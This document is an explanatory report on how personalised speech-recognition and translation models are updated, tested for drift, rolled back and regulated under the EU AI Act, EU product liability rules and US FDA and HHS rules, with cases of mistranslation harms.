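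The results were not broken down by accent or impairment. In line with those results, Google's personal models helped people with severe speech disorders most. But people with severe disorders do not always benefit, as an outdated personal model for one person with ALS showed.

The evidence on accents is much thinner. Comparing groups is also statistically harder than comparing two models, because two models can transcribe the same recordings but two groups of people can't supply the same speech. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) therefore uses a different significance test for groups, based on repeated random sampling. If only ten people in a test share an accent, collecting more speech from each of them does little to show how well the system works for others with that accent.

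### Benchmarks for long-term use

A benchmark for these systems would need to follow the same people for months and record their corrections and their changes of subject and voice. Recent benchmarks cover only parts of this. LibriContinual uses only audiobooks. *PALM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models that process audio can use information about particular speakers. Its user profiles come from simulated conversations, and it includes neither a long history of use nor updates to a stored memory.

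*AutoPersona* (2026) compares ways for text assistants to apply a user's preferences over three successive stages of use, in tasks such as ordering food. When the assistant received the preferences only at the start of each task, it met 73.8% of requirements in the first stage but only 69.2% in the third, a decline that a test of the first stage alone would have missed. A widely used memory system also declined, while the researchers' own method, which looks up preferences repeatedly during a task, stayed fairly stable.

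*LUCid* (2026) warns that systems can do well on many existing benchmarks by retrieving past messages that resemble the current request. Its tests require systems to find relevant information that is worded differently from the request. Translation has the same problem. A client's instruction to address customers formally applies to every later letter, but a memory that searches for similar sentences may never find the instruction if no letter resembles it.

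## Accepting, rejecting and undoing updates

Measuring a personal model protects its user only if a bad result can stop or reverse an update. A careful system therefore treats each update as a proposal:

1. Copy the current model and train the copy, called the candidate, on the new examples.
2. Test the candidate and at least one earlier version on the same material.
3. Switch to the candidate if it passes, and discard it if it fails.
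4. Keep the earlier version and a record of what changed.
5. Watch the new version in use.
6. Restore an earlier version if a fault appears.

Some systems skip the second step. Google's phone procedure for disordered speech, for example, always kept the weights from the last round.

### Drift without an acceptance test

In *Robust Continuous On-Device Personalization for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Sim, Chandorkar and colleagues at Google (2021) simulated many rounds of unattended training. When their program accepted the personal model after every round, the model could eventually drift significantly, with its behaviour changing gradually over many updates. To address this, they introduced criteria that a model had to meet before the program accepted it.

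*Training End-to-End Speech-to-Text Models on Mobile Phones* (Zitha, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes criteria that use the loss and the word error rate (WER) on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. *ValSub*, a Samsung study (Mehmood, Saravanan and colleagues, 2025), bases one of its comparison methods on that work. That method tests only recordings that the original model transcribed perfectly. Any error on these is a negative flip, so the test can reveal damage but not improvement.

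*Fast Contextual Adaptation with Neural Associative Memory for On-Device Personalized Speech Recognition* (Munkhdalai, Sim and colleagues, 2021) used Sim and colleagues' safeguards in simulated training for 100 speakers. Over five rounds, the word error rate on sentences with unusual names fell from 36.0% to 29.2%. This is encouraging, but five rounds are too few to rule out slow drift, and the experiment didn't test the same training without the safeguards.

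The experiment also shows why an acceptance test should cover the whole system, including any word list.

| How the recogniser used a list of names | WER before training | WER after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 36.0% | 29.2% |
| Fixed bonus for listed names | 29.4% | 30.0% |
| List built into the network | 28.8% | 26.4% |

The bonus helped the original model a lot but made the trained one slightly worse. Munkhdalai and colleagues had tuned it for the original weights, and it didn't suit the new ones. The update would have passed a test of the weights alone.

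Phones often round weights to save storage space, and Sim and colleagues found that rounding them between training rounds could prevent effective learning. If the stored values are 0.01 apart and training raises a weight by 0.002, rounding returns the weight to its old value, and the next training round starts from the same place.

Sim and colleagues solved this by adding noise to the rounded weights at the start of each round. In this example, if the noise is spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, the weight has a 20% chance of ending one step higher, so it rises by 0.002 on average. Because rounding changes the model, the acceptance test should run on the rounded weights that the phone will use.

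### Small losses that add up

An acceptance test usually allows a small loss, because a strict ban on any loss would block many useful updates. The main design error is to measure that loss against the previous version. If each round may raise the WER by a fraction t of its current value, the WER after n rounds can reach:

WER after n rounds = starting WER × (1 + t)ⁿ

With a starting WER of 10% and a tolerance of 1.5%, the limits are as follows.

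| Accepted rounds | Limit when compared with the previous version | Limit when compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.15% | 10.15% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 10.15% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 10.15% |
| 50 | 21.1% | 10.15% |

A system that updates nightly could double its errors in about seven weeks while passing every test, if each test compares the new version only with the previous one. Barring measurement error, comparing every candidate with the same fixed version prevents this.

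A similar mistake can occur within one round. Zitha and colleagues compare each pass through the training data with the previous one, save the weights if the results improve, and stop training if the results worsen twice in a row. Suppose the error rates over five passes are 10%, 12%, 11%, 13% and 12%. Training continues because the error rate never rises twice in a row, and the program saves the weights from the third pass and then the fifth, although the first pass had a lower error rate than either. Comparing each pass with the best so far would avoid this.

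The clearest evidence on compounding losses comes from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), which simulated rules for approving updates to a diagnostic program. The tests allowed an update to lose up to five percentage points on one measure of accuracy if it improved another. In one simulation, each candidate update was slightly worse on one measure and improved by half as much on the other. In a second, the candidates improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over the two measures.

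| Versions compared with each candidate | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| The last accepted version | 72% | 80% |
| The first version | 78% | 75% |
| All accepted versions | 78% | 80% |
| None, because the program never updates | 79% | 70% |

Comparing candidate updates only with the last accepted version let accuracy decline. Comparing them only with the first version prevented that decline but allowed the program to lose later gains, because a candidate could be much worse than the current version and still better than the first. The rule that compared each candidate with all accepted versions and limited the expected number of bad approvals did well in both simulations.

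Stricter rules can delay good updates. In a third simulation, the developer kept retraining the program on a growing set of data. Final accuracy was about 95% or 96% whether the program accepted every update or used the strict rule, but average accuracy over the whole run was about 92% when it accepted every update and 84% with the strict rule. The same delay could be a problem for a personal recogniser that starts badly, since its user needs the early improvements most. In the simulations of Google's phone procedure, most of the improvement came in the first four of ten rounds, so a developer might reasonably allow more risk early on and less later.

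Repeated testing also gives bad updates many chances to pass. If a test accepts 5% of harmful updates and a faulty program produces one every night, about 18 will pass in a year. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such errors can accumulate, and that earlier methods for controlling them assume the data do not change over time.

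Feng and colleagues simulated a case where this assumption fails. Every candidate was worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times. Under the strict rule, accuracy ended at 63%, compared with 77% for the original program. A personal model could have the same problem if its user spends a month on one subject and then returns to another.

A personal recogniser could compare each candidate update with the base model on general speech, with one limit on the total loss of accuracy. It could also compare the candidate with the accepted versions it still holds, using the user's recent recordings. It needs the earlier versions themselves because their old scores came from different recordings.

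### A test set small enough for a phone

The general-speech test is difficult to run on a phone. Mehmood and colleagues started with a test set of 5,000 recordings, which contain six hours of speech and take up about 700 megabytes in a common uncompressed format. If a phone transcribed speech ten times faster than people speak, each test would take 36 minutes, and testing after each of 15 passes through the training data would take nine hours. A set of 100 recordings would take up about 14 megabytes, and each test would take 43 seconds.

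The difficulty is choosing 100 recordings that react to training in the same way as the full 5,000. Mehmood and colleagues did this on a server, without data from the eventual users. They grouped other recordings by voice to create 72 imitation users with 24 recordings each, then fine-tuned the recogniser for each one with four combinations of learning rate and training length. After each of these 288 runs, they measured forgetting on the full test set:

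forgetting = (WER after training − WER before training) / WER before training

They then searched for a small set that gave similar results. The search began with 20 random sets of 100 recordings. In each generation, the program kept the ten best sets, combined parts of them to make ten new ones, and randomly replaced 10% of the recordings in the new sets. It stopped after 650 generations. The search needed little computation because the program had already stored the transcripts from every run and only had to count their errors again.

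The best measure of similarity was the Canberra distance. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the forgetting scores on the full set, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those on the small set, it is:

D = |a₁ − b₁| / (|a₁| + |b₁|) + |a₂ − b₂| / (|a₂| + |b₂|) + …

A score of 3% adds 0.2 to the distance when the full set gives 2%, and so does a score of 30% when the full set gives 20%. A few runs with severe forgetting therefore cannot dominate the choice.

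On the phone, the program measures forgetting on the small chosen set after each pass through the user's recordings (an epoch). It stops when forgetting exceeds the limit or after 15 epochs, and returns the last weights that were within the limit, even if later weights worked better for the user.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on seven people from one region, each with 100 recordings of commands to open apps or contact people. They calculated how many epochs the full test set would have allowed and how far the number from each small set was from that. The table shows the average error in epochs.

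| Test set of 100 recordings | Limit 1.0% | Limit 1.5% | Limit 2.0% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the search | 2.86 | 3.83 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Random set 1 | 2.71 | 4.07 | 4.57 | 3.78 |
| Random set 2 | 8.17 | 6.79 | 5.86 | 6.94 |
| Random set 3 | 10.36 | 8.88 | 6.71 | 8.65 |
| Recordings the original model got right | 5.86 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.39 |

The chosen set was the most accurate on average, but only slightly better than the best random one. An error of 3.39 epochs is still large when the maximum is 15. Set size had an erratic effect. At the 1.5% limit, sets of 50 recordings were off by 2.21 epochs, sets of 500 by 7.88 and sets of 1,000 by 3.76. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that their search may have needed more changes per generation to find good large sets.

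Small sets are unreliable because a single difficult recording could decide when training stops. The original recogniser had a WER of 9.43% on general speech. If 100 recordings contain about 1,000 words, it would make about 94 errors on them, and a 1.5% limit would allow between one and two more.

The study is also limited by its narrow sample of seven people from one region and its use of Samsung's own recordings and recogniser. It shows how closely a small test's results match a large one's, not whether users got better models. Each person's model went through only one training session, so the study did not test drift over many updates. Since the test covers only general speech, a model could pass even if it has become worse at recognising the user's second language or inserts a contact's name where nobody said it.

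*MobileASR* (2023) describes a phone program that stops training if the battery or free memory runs low, or if accuracy stops improving for a set number of epochs. Saved weights allow training to resume. But the published pseudocode counts an epoch as a failure to improve when the error rate falls, which is the opposite of what the text describes. This is probably a slip in the paper, but a product with the same mistake would stop training because the model was improving. Developers should check that an acceptance test rejects a deliberately damaged model.

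### Testing on the user's own speech

An update should not make the user's own speech harder to recognise, even if it preserves recognition of general speech. Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts or rejects each personal keyboard model, using rules based on tests across many phones.

Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, describe how Apple tests speech recognition on devices that hold no correct transcripts. They rejected user corrections as test data because these mostly contain the errors that users notice. Instead, a separate model estimates how likely each word is to be right, and the estimated WER is:

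estimated WER = 100 × (1 − average confidence) + ρ

The constant ρ allows for missing words, which have no confidence score. On 3,654 requests with human transcripts, the estimate was 12.1% and the true WER was 12.0%. On users' devices, the estimate was 14.4% with 10,000 requests and settled at about 13% only once there were 100,000 or more. The estimate can help a company compare settings across many users, but it is far too noisy for judging one person's nightly update.

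Paulik and colleagues also had to use confidence signals that were largely independent of the personal vocabulary. Otherwise, an update could pass the test by directly raising the confidence scores of incorrect transcriptions. This problem is harder to avoid when updates change the network's weights.

*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that current tools often miss behavioural faults in personal models, because tests of trustworthiness assume access to models and data that private training restricts. It recommends combining private training with checks that are equally private and look for unequal performance, misleading confidence and failures on unfamiliar input.

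### Releasing changes in stages

A company can release a new common model to 1% of users, check the results and then expand. It can't release a personal model in stages, because that model has only one user. But the rules for training personal models are usually the same for everyone, so the company can release changes to those rules in stages.

Paulik and colleagues describe a similar process at Apple, where the system first tries new settings on interactions stored on users' devices, without changing what the users see. Teams then usually run a live comparison in which only some users receive the new settings. The first test can cover many settings quickly, but it does not replace the live comparison. In an experiment with personalised news, new settings reduced the prediction error by 86% but raised daily article views by only 1.98%. In another run, which defined a successful prediction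 differently, the error fell by 23% and views rose by 1.87%.

To test an update for a single user, a dictation app could silently run the updated model alongside the current one for a few days and ask the user what they said in sentences that the two models transcribe differently. This would provide correct transcripts where the choice of model matters, but it would double the computation and take some of the user's time.

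### When the base model changes

A personal model can also change when the developer replaces the base model it is built on. In *Incremental learning for RNN-Transducer based speech recognition models*, Baby, D'Alterio and Mendelev describe updating a recogniser at Amazon with several rounds of monthly data. Mixing old and new recordings avoided any loss of accuracy on the old data. That result covers only the shared model, so a personal adapter trained on last month's version might still stop working properly with the new one.

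Suppose one unit in a network responds to "s" and another to "f", and an adapter strengthens the first because its user pronounces "s" faintly. A newly trained base model could do the same job with the two units' roles swapped, so the old adapter would strengthen "f" instead. After a light update to the base model, most units would probably keep their roles and the adapter might still help, but only a test can show whether it does.

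Blake Crosley quotes Apple as requiring a new adapter for each version of the language model built into its devices, and an app without a compatible adapter produces an error. These adapters belong to apps rather than individual users, but a personal adapter would face the same constraint. According to a June 2026 reply in Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit* forum thread, Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. Apps that relied on them need another way to adapt.

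Freezing the base model may only postpone the problem. Microsoft's *What is custom speech?* says a deployed speech model stays fixed until the customer updates it, but only for a limited time. Customers can train on a base model for one year after the quarter in which Microsoft created it, and transcribe with it for two years. For a base model created in February 2026, training would end around March 2027 and transcription around March 2028. Microsoft's *Custom speech model lifecycle* tells customers to recreate their custom models periodically from the latest base model.

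Retraining is possible only if the old examples still exist. Google's Pixel 7 phones save voice interactions on the device for personalised recognition, according to *Google Assistant Uses On-Device AI for Pixel 7 and 7 Pro*. Google's experimental procedure for disordered speech needs each recording only until a training round ends. This protects privacy, but the user would have to record the phrases again after a change of base model. A Google patent, *On-device speech synthesis of textual segments for training of on-device speech recognition*, describes a phone replacing its stored recogniser with a new common one, which would erase any personal changes in the old weights unless the phone stored them separately.

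Stored memories carry over to a new model better, but some need changes. A word list remains readable, though its bonus may need retuning, as it did for Munkhdalai and colleagues after much smaller changes. A nearest-neighbour translation store contains numbers computed by the old model, so the developer has to rebuild it from the original sentence pairs. Voiceprints also have to be rebuilt, from recordings, if the network that computes them changes.

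To limit negative flips when a model is replaced, *MUSCLE* proposes training a "compatibility adapter" that keeps the new model's behaviour closer to the old one's. It argues that even repeating some of the old model's mistakes can make the change smoother for users. This is sensible for harmless mistakes that users have learned to work around, but a developer should not preserve a wrong drug name just for consistency.

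When the base model changes, the acceptance test should compare the old personal model, the new base model alone, and the new base model with retrained personal changes. Testing the new base model alone matters because better base models have made personal models unnecessary for some people.

### Going back to an earlier version

To undo an update, a system needs more than a copy of the old weights. Each saved version should have a record of:

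- the base model and the personal weights;
- the word list or memory and its settings;
- the examples used in the update;
- the test results and the date.

Restoring old weights while keeping a newer word list could create a combination that nobody has tested. If a false correction caused the fault and stays in the training data, the next update may reintroduce the fault.

Saved versions can take up little storage. In the experiment by Munkhdalai and colleagues, training changed 3.4 million weights per speaker. At one byte each, 50 versions would take about 170 megabytes. If a fault appeared during 50 updates and stayed, a program could find the responsible update in at most six tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

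An old version may no longer suit a user whose speech has changed, so the system should test it on recent recordings before restoring it. The system should then retrain it on the good examples collected since.

Users also need a way to act when automatic tests miss a fault. "Undo the last update", "return to the base model" and "delete what the system has learned" do different things, and a single reset button can leave users unsure which one it does. Returning to the base model could make a phone almost unusable for someone with severely disordered speech, so the app should keep the personal model until the user confirms its deletion.

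Current products offer parts of this. LILT's reset retrains the model on all confirmed segments, so a mistake in one of them could return. Wispr Flow lets users delete learned words. Customers of Microsoft's custom speech service choose which model to deploy, so they should be able to go back to an earlier one until the expiry date described in Microsoft's *Deploy a custom speech model*. The organisation that runs the service makes that choice, not the person speaking. There is little public evidence that any dictation product shows users earlier versions of their personal model and lets them choose one from before a fault began.

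## Oversight and legal duties when every user has a different version

Suppose a hospital tests a dictation system for a month, approves it and gives it to 500 doctors. If the system then retrains on each doctor's speech and corrections, the hospital may soon have 500 different versions that it never tested and no auditor has seen. An acceptance test reduces the risk, but it relies on the developer's software to check the developer's own updates.

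An auditor could test a random sample of the personal models. If 1% of a large number of models have a serious fault, the probability that a sample of n models contains none of the faulty ones is about:

0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a service's models are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of the faulty ones. Finding no faults in such a sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of the models are faulty, but in a service with 100,000 users, almost 1,000 people could still have a faulty one. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 models. A hospital with 500 models, five of them faulty, would have to test about 225 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. These figures assume that the test always detects the fault, and the result goes out of date with the next update. An auditor therefore also needs to examine the learning rule, acceptance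 test and records that all the versions share.

### What each party can see and stop

| Party | Can observe | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The base model, the learning rule and combined statistics; personal models only if the data leaves the device | Updates for everyone |
| Deploying organisation | Finished documents, complaints, shared memories | Use of the system for a task; adaptation, if the product has a switch |
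| User | Errors they notice in their own output | Their own use; entries they can delete |
| Regulator | Documentation, test results, incident reports | Sales of a product; practices that break the law |

Privacy protections are one reason developers can't fully see how their systems behave. When Google trained a model on users' corrections without collecting them, its engineers could not read the edits that had damaged it. The law also limits what developers can see of police use. *Recital 155*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, calls for developers to monitor high-risk systems after release, partly because some continue to learn. But this monitoring excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a developer may know least about how its system behaves in some of the most serious cases.

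The deploying organisation sees the documents but seldom sees the changes to the system that produced them. LILT gives its customers some control by letting them switch adaptation off. Users see the most output, but they overlook errors, and an official who does not speak an applicant's language cannot check a translation.

The person described in a transcript or translation, such as a patient, defendant or asylum seeker, usually can't inspect the system or stop an update, and may learn of an error only after a decision has been made. Anyone investigating the error would need the original recording or source text, the system's first output, the final text and a record of which version of the system was used.

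### Documented harms

A bad translation can lead to an arrest. In October 2017, *Haaretz* reported that Israeli police had detained a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him after several hours of questioning.

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search a car. The Spanish question could mean "Can I find the car?" The judge excluded the drugs the trooper found, because the exchange did not establish valid consent.

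Mistranslating a single pronoun can make an asylum seeker's accounts appear inconsistent. In 2023, the news site *Rest of World* reported that a US court had rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim. She had told interviewers that she went through one event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A volunteer translator found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

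Public evidence from hospitals is mostly about errors rather than injuries. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* cites a 2021 study of emergency departments by Taira and colleagues, in which Google Translate kept the overall meaning of 82.5% of discharge instructions, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. Physicians have also signed dictated notes that still contained clinically significant errors. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that thousands of clinicians were using Nabla's transcription tool, which was based on Whisper, a model that can invent text. The tool deleted the original audio, so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

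None of these accounts attributes an error to adaptation. Facebook and Google gave the public shared models, and the text Whisper invents comes from its base model. This is only weak evidence that adaptation is safe, because few adaptive systems may have been in use in such settings. An investigator without the earlier version also could not tell whether an update had caused an error.

Adaptation could make such errors more systematic. Suppose an asylum officer's translation system learns to translate a dialect word for "cousin" as "brother". It could then create the same apparent contradiction in many applicants' stories, while a colleague's system translates the word correctly. This is a realistic possibility, since Moerman and colleagues have already tested an adaptive system on messages for asylum seekers.

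### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on the providers of high-risk systems, who are usually the developers. If such a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later input. The provider must also take suitable measures against any of these "feedback loops" that remain. For example, a speech recogniser might misspell a surname and then train on the unedited transcript. Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

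The duty is sensible but vague. It sets no limit on how much accuracy a system may lose, and the technical standards that should add detail are late. The duty also leaves unclear which systems "continue to learn". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) quote the Act's definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recogniser that retrains its weights clearly continues to learn, but a fixed model with a growing translation memory may not, even though a bad entry in the memory can also affect later output.

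Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that is substantially modified must undergo a new conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Nightly updates that meet these conditions can therefore continue without a new assessment each time.

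The value of this rule depends on how precise the description is. An auditor would learn almost nothing from "The system adapts to its user." A useful description would list the weights and memories that may change, the signals that may change them, and the largest loss of accuracy the provider will accept. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also does the assessment itself, so an outside auditor may not have examined even the base model.

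#### Which speech and translation uses are high-risk

Dictation and translation are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but they can be part of a use that is on the list. The table gives the most likely classification of several examples.

| Use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Private dictation or ordinary business translation | Not high-risk |
| Dictating notes into a medical record | Usually not high-risk, unless it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment |
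| Translating incoming letters so that officials can file them | Probably exempt |
| Translating testimony that officials use to judge an asylum claim | Unsettled, with a good case for high-risk |
| Classifying emergency calls from their transcripts | High-risk |
| Judging the reliability of evidence for the police | High-risk |
| Confirming a claimed identity by voice | Outside the Act's high-risk category for biometric identification |

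The uncertainty about testimony comes from an exemption for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. The Act's preamble lists speech processing and the translation of initial documents as examples of preparatory work. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret the exemption narrowly. They would exempt a tool that scans visa files, converts them to text and sorts them into fixed folders, provided it does not rank or hide documents or assess credibility, but not a component of a larger system whose combined output materially influences an individual decision.

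The Afghan case shows how one word in a translation of testimony can affect the outcome, even though the translation makes no recommendation. Treating such translations as preparatory would ignore how officials use them. The European Commission also explains that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by requiring human involvement alone.

A system could also lose its exemption through personalisation, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment tool loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters who use it, although the decisions concern job applicants. Learning how an official pronounces names probably isn't profiling, since it doesn't evaluate the official. Inferring an official's preferences or working habits comes closer to profiling. Under the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER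 III*, a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and give them to the authorities on request.

#### When the duties begin

None of the Article 15 duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems connected with regulated products, such as medical devices.

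Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. If an adaptive system learns under a fixed rule, a company could argue that its design stays the same however far its personal models drift. A recogniser released in November 2027 might then adapt for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as asylum offices and courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change.

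Once the duties apply, high-risk systems must automatically record events, and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An asylum appeal can take longer than that, so an organisation that keeps logs for only six months may be unable to explain a disputed translation. The European Union's amendments allow bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation through the market regulators. The EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to correct violations, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The amendments list "AI systems that learn from their environment" as a separate category for assessment bodies, which suggests that lawmakers expect audits of these systems to require particular expertise.

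### Who pays when a learned error injures someone

The EU's new product liability rules apply much sooner. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products generally remain under the previous rules. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the cutoff from 9 December to 8 December.

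Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The ability to learn does not in itself make a product defective, but according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

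A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The manufacturer of an adaptive recogniser could easily use this defence, since the fault may come from a later update. The directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A modification made by someone else counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A company that invites doctors to train its software by correcting it has probably consented to the resulting changes.

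Suppose a doctor's mistaken corrections teach a recogniser to write "50 mg" when the doctor says "15 mg", and a patient is injured by the overdose. The patient could claim compensation from the manufacturer if the recogniser was defective. The manufacturer could not reduce the claim by blaming the doctor, because the directive does not allow reductions for the acts of third parties. The manufacturer could still argue that the product was safe enough, for example because it told doctors to check every dose. No court has yet decided how much such a warning counts under the new rules.

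The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult if the personal model has changed since. Under the European Union's directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company does not. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but this will be harder if it has not kept the version that wrote the dose.

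Many of the harms in this section fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If an update destroyed a private user's stored recordings, the user might therefore have a claim. A refused asylum application or a lost business contract is not in itself covered, though other laws may provide a remedy.

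### American rules for devices and translations

The United States has a scheme similar to Article 43, but only for medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

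The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan should also specify whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. The scheme can therefore, in principle, cover personal models if the manufacturer can test them as the protocol requires.

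Most speech and translation products fall outside the scheme because they are not medical devices. Software that only turns a doctor's speech into a note is not usually intended to diagnose or treat anyone, and the law excludes many record-keeping and administrative programs. General translation services are normally outside the scheme too, even when a nurse uses one with a patient. But a program that analysed a patient's voice for signs of disease would probably be a medical device.

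The FDA classifies powered communication aids for people with impaired speech as devices when they are intended for medical purposes, but it generally exempts them from review before sale, so manufacturers usually have no application to which they could attach a plan. Some of the people who depend most on a personal model may therefore use one that no regulator has reviewed.

For translation in health care, the more important rule concerns the output. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under its regulations, which appear in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

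- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions on gender identity in the same rule, but the review requirement was not affected. In a Federal Register (2026) notice, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on machine translation, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The government's unofficial online edition of the regulations, current as of 20 July 2026, still contains the requirement.

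Enforcement may nevertheless weaken. On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This liability applies to policies that harm one group more than others without intentional discrimination. The change does not repeal the translation rule, which is a separate regulation, but it could mean that HHS is less interested in cases where language access is poor through neglect.

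The rule allows some flexibility in emergencies. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, by the lawyer Nguyen (2026), describes a December 2024 letter in which HHS accepts that a translator may sometimes have to check the text afterwards, as soon as practicable. HHS also recommends warning patients that a machine translation may contain errors. It had earlier declined to require human review of every machine translation.

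Reviewing the output works well for adaptive systems because the translator checks the document the patient will receive, whichever version of the model produced it. But the rule leaves less critical translations unreviewed, and a system could still learn from them. The rule also doesn't cover errors in a doctor's dictated notes.

### Frozen, bounded or free adaptation

A frozen system keeps using the version its auditors tested until someone approves another. This is the strongest policy when people may later need to reconstruct a decision, because a court can run the same recording through the same model. Two asylum officers who enter the same sentence with the same settings should also get comparable results. A frozen model still makes errors, but an organisation that discovers one can warn every user about it.

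Freezing personal models for safety disadvantages people whose speech or needs change. In the study of people with ALS whose speech declined, retraining on recent recordings recovered part of the accuracy their personal models had lost, which would have been impossible if the models had been frozen. An approved word list can help a frozen system handle new names, but it can't do much for a changing voice.

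Adaptation within approved bounds gives auditors something stable to examine while still letting users benefit from learning, which is the best argument for it. For a medical recogniser, the bounds might allow changes only to an adapter, forbid training on unedited text, and limit the total loss of accuracy compared with one fixed version. They might also require every update to pass a test of doses, drug names and words such as "not". Article 43 and the FDA's plans both support this approach.

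Bounds on how much a model can change may fail unusual users if they are designed for typical ones. In the Flemish experiment, the method that best protected other languages learned much less of the strongly dialectal speech. A person with severely impaired speech may likewise need larger changes than an average user's bounds allow. A developer could give such a user wider bounds, because their personal model need not work well for anyone else, and still keep the tests for dangerous errors.

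Letting a system adapt freely under monitoring makes most sense where the user sees each result, can correct it easily and bears most of the consequences. Someone dictating shopping lists or private messages may prefer a system that improves quickly to one that rejects useful updates. Strict approval delays good updates, as simulations by Feng and colleagues showed.

Monitoring is much less convincing as a protection for other people. It can detect a collapse in accuracy quickly, but may take months to detect a small rise in one user's error rate. By then, a wrong dose or a mistranslated answer could already have caused harm. Statistics from many users help developers find faults in the learning rule, but they may not reveal an error that the system learned from only one user.

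How freely a system may adapt should depend mainly on who its errors would harm. Free adaptation is reasonable for private dictation if the user can undo it. Medical dictation needs approved limits on adaptation, because errors by the doctor's personal model can harm the patient. For testimony in courts and asylum cases, the safer default is to freeze the model's weights, use a reviewed glossary, and have a qualified person check the translation. If a witness can be understood only with a personal model, the court should allow one, save the exact version and the recording, and have someone familiar with the witness's speech check the transcript.
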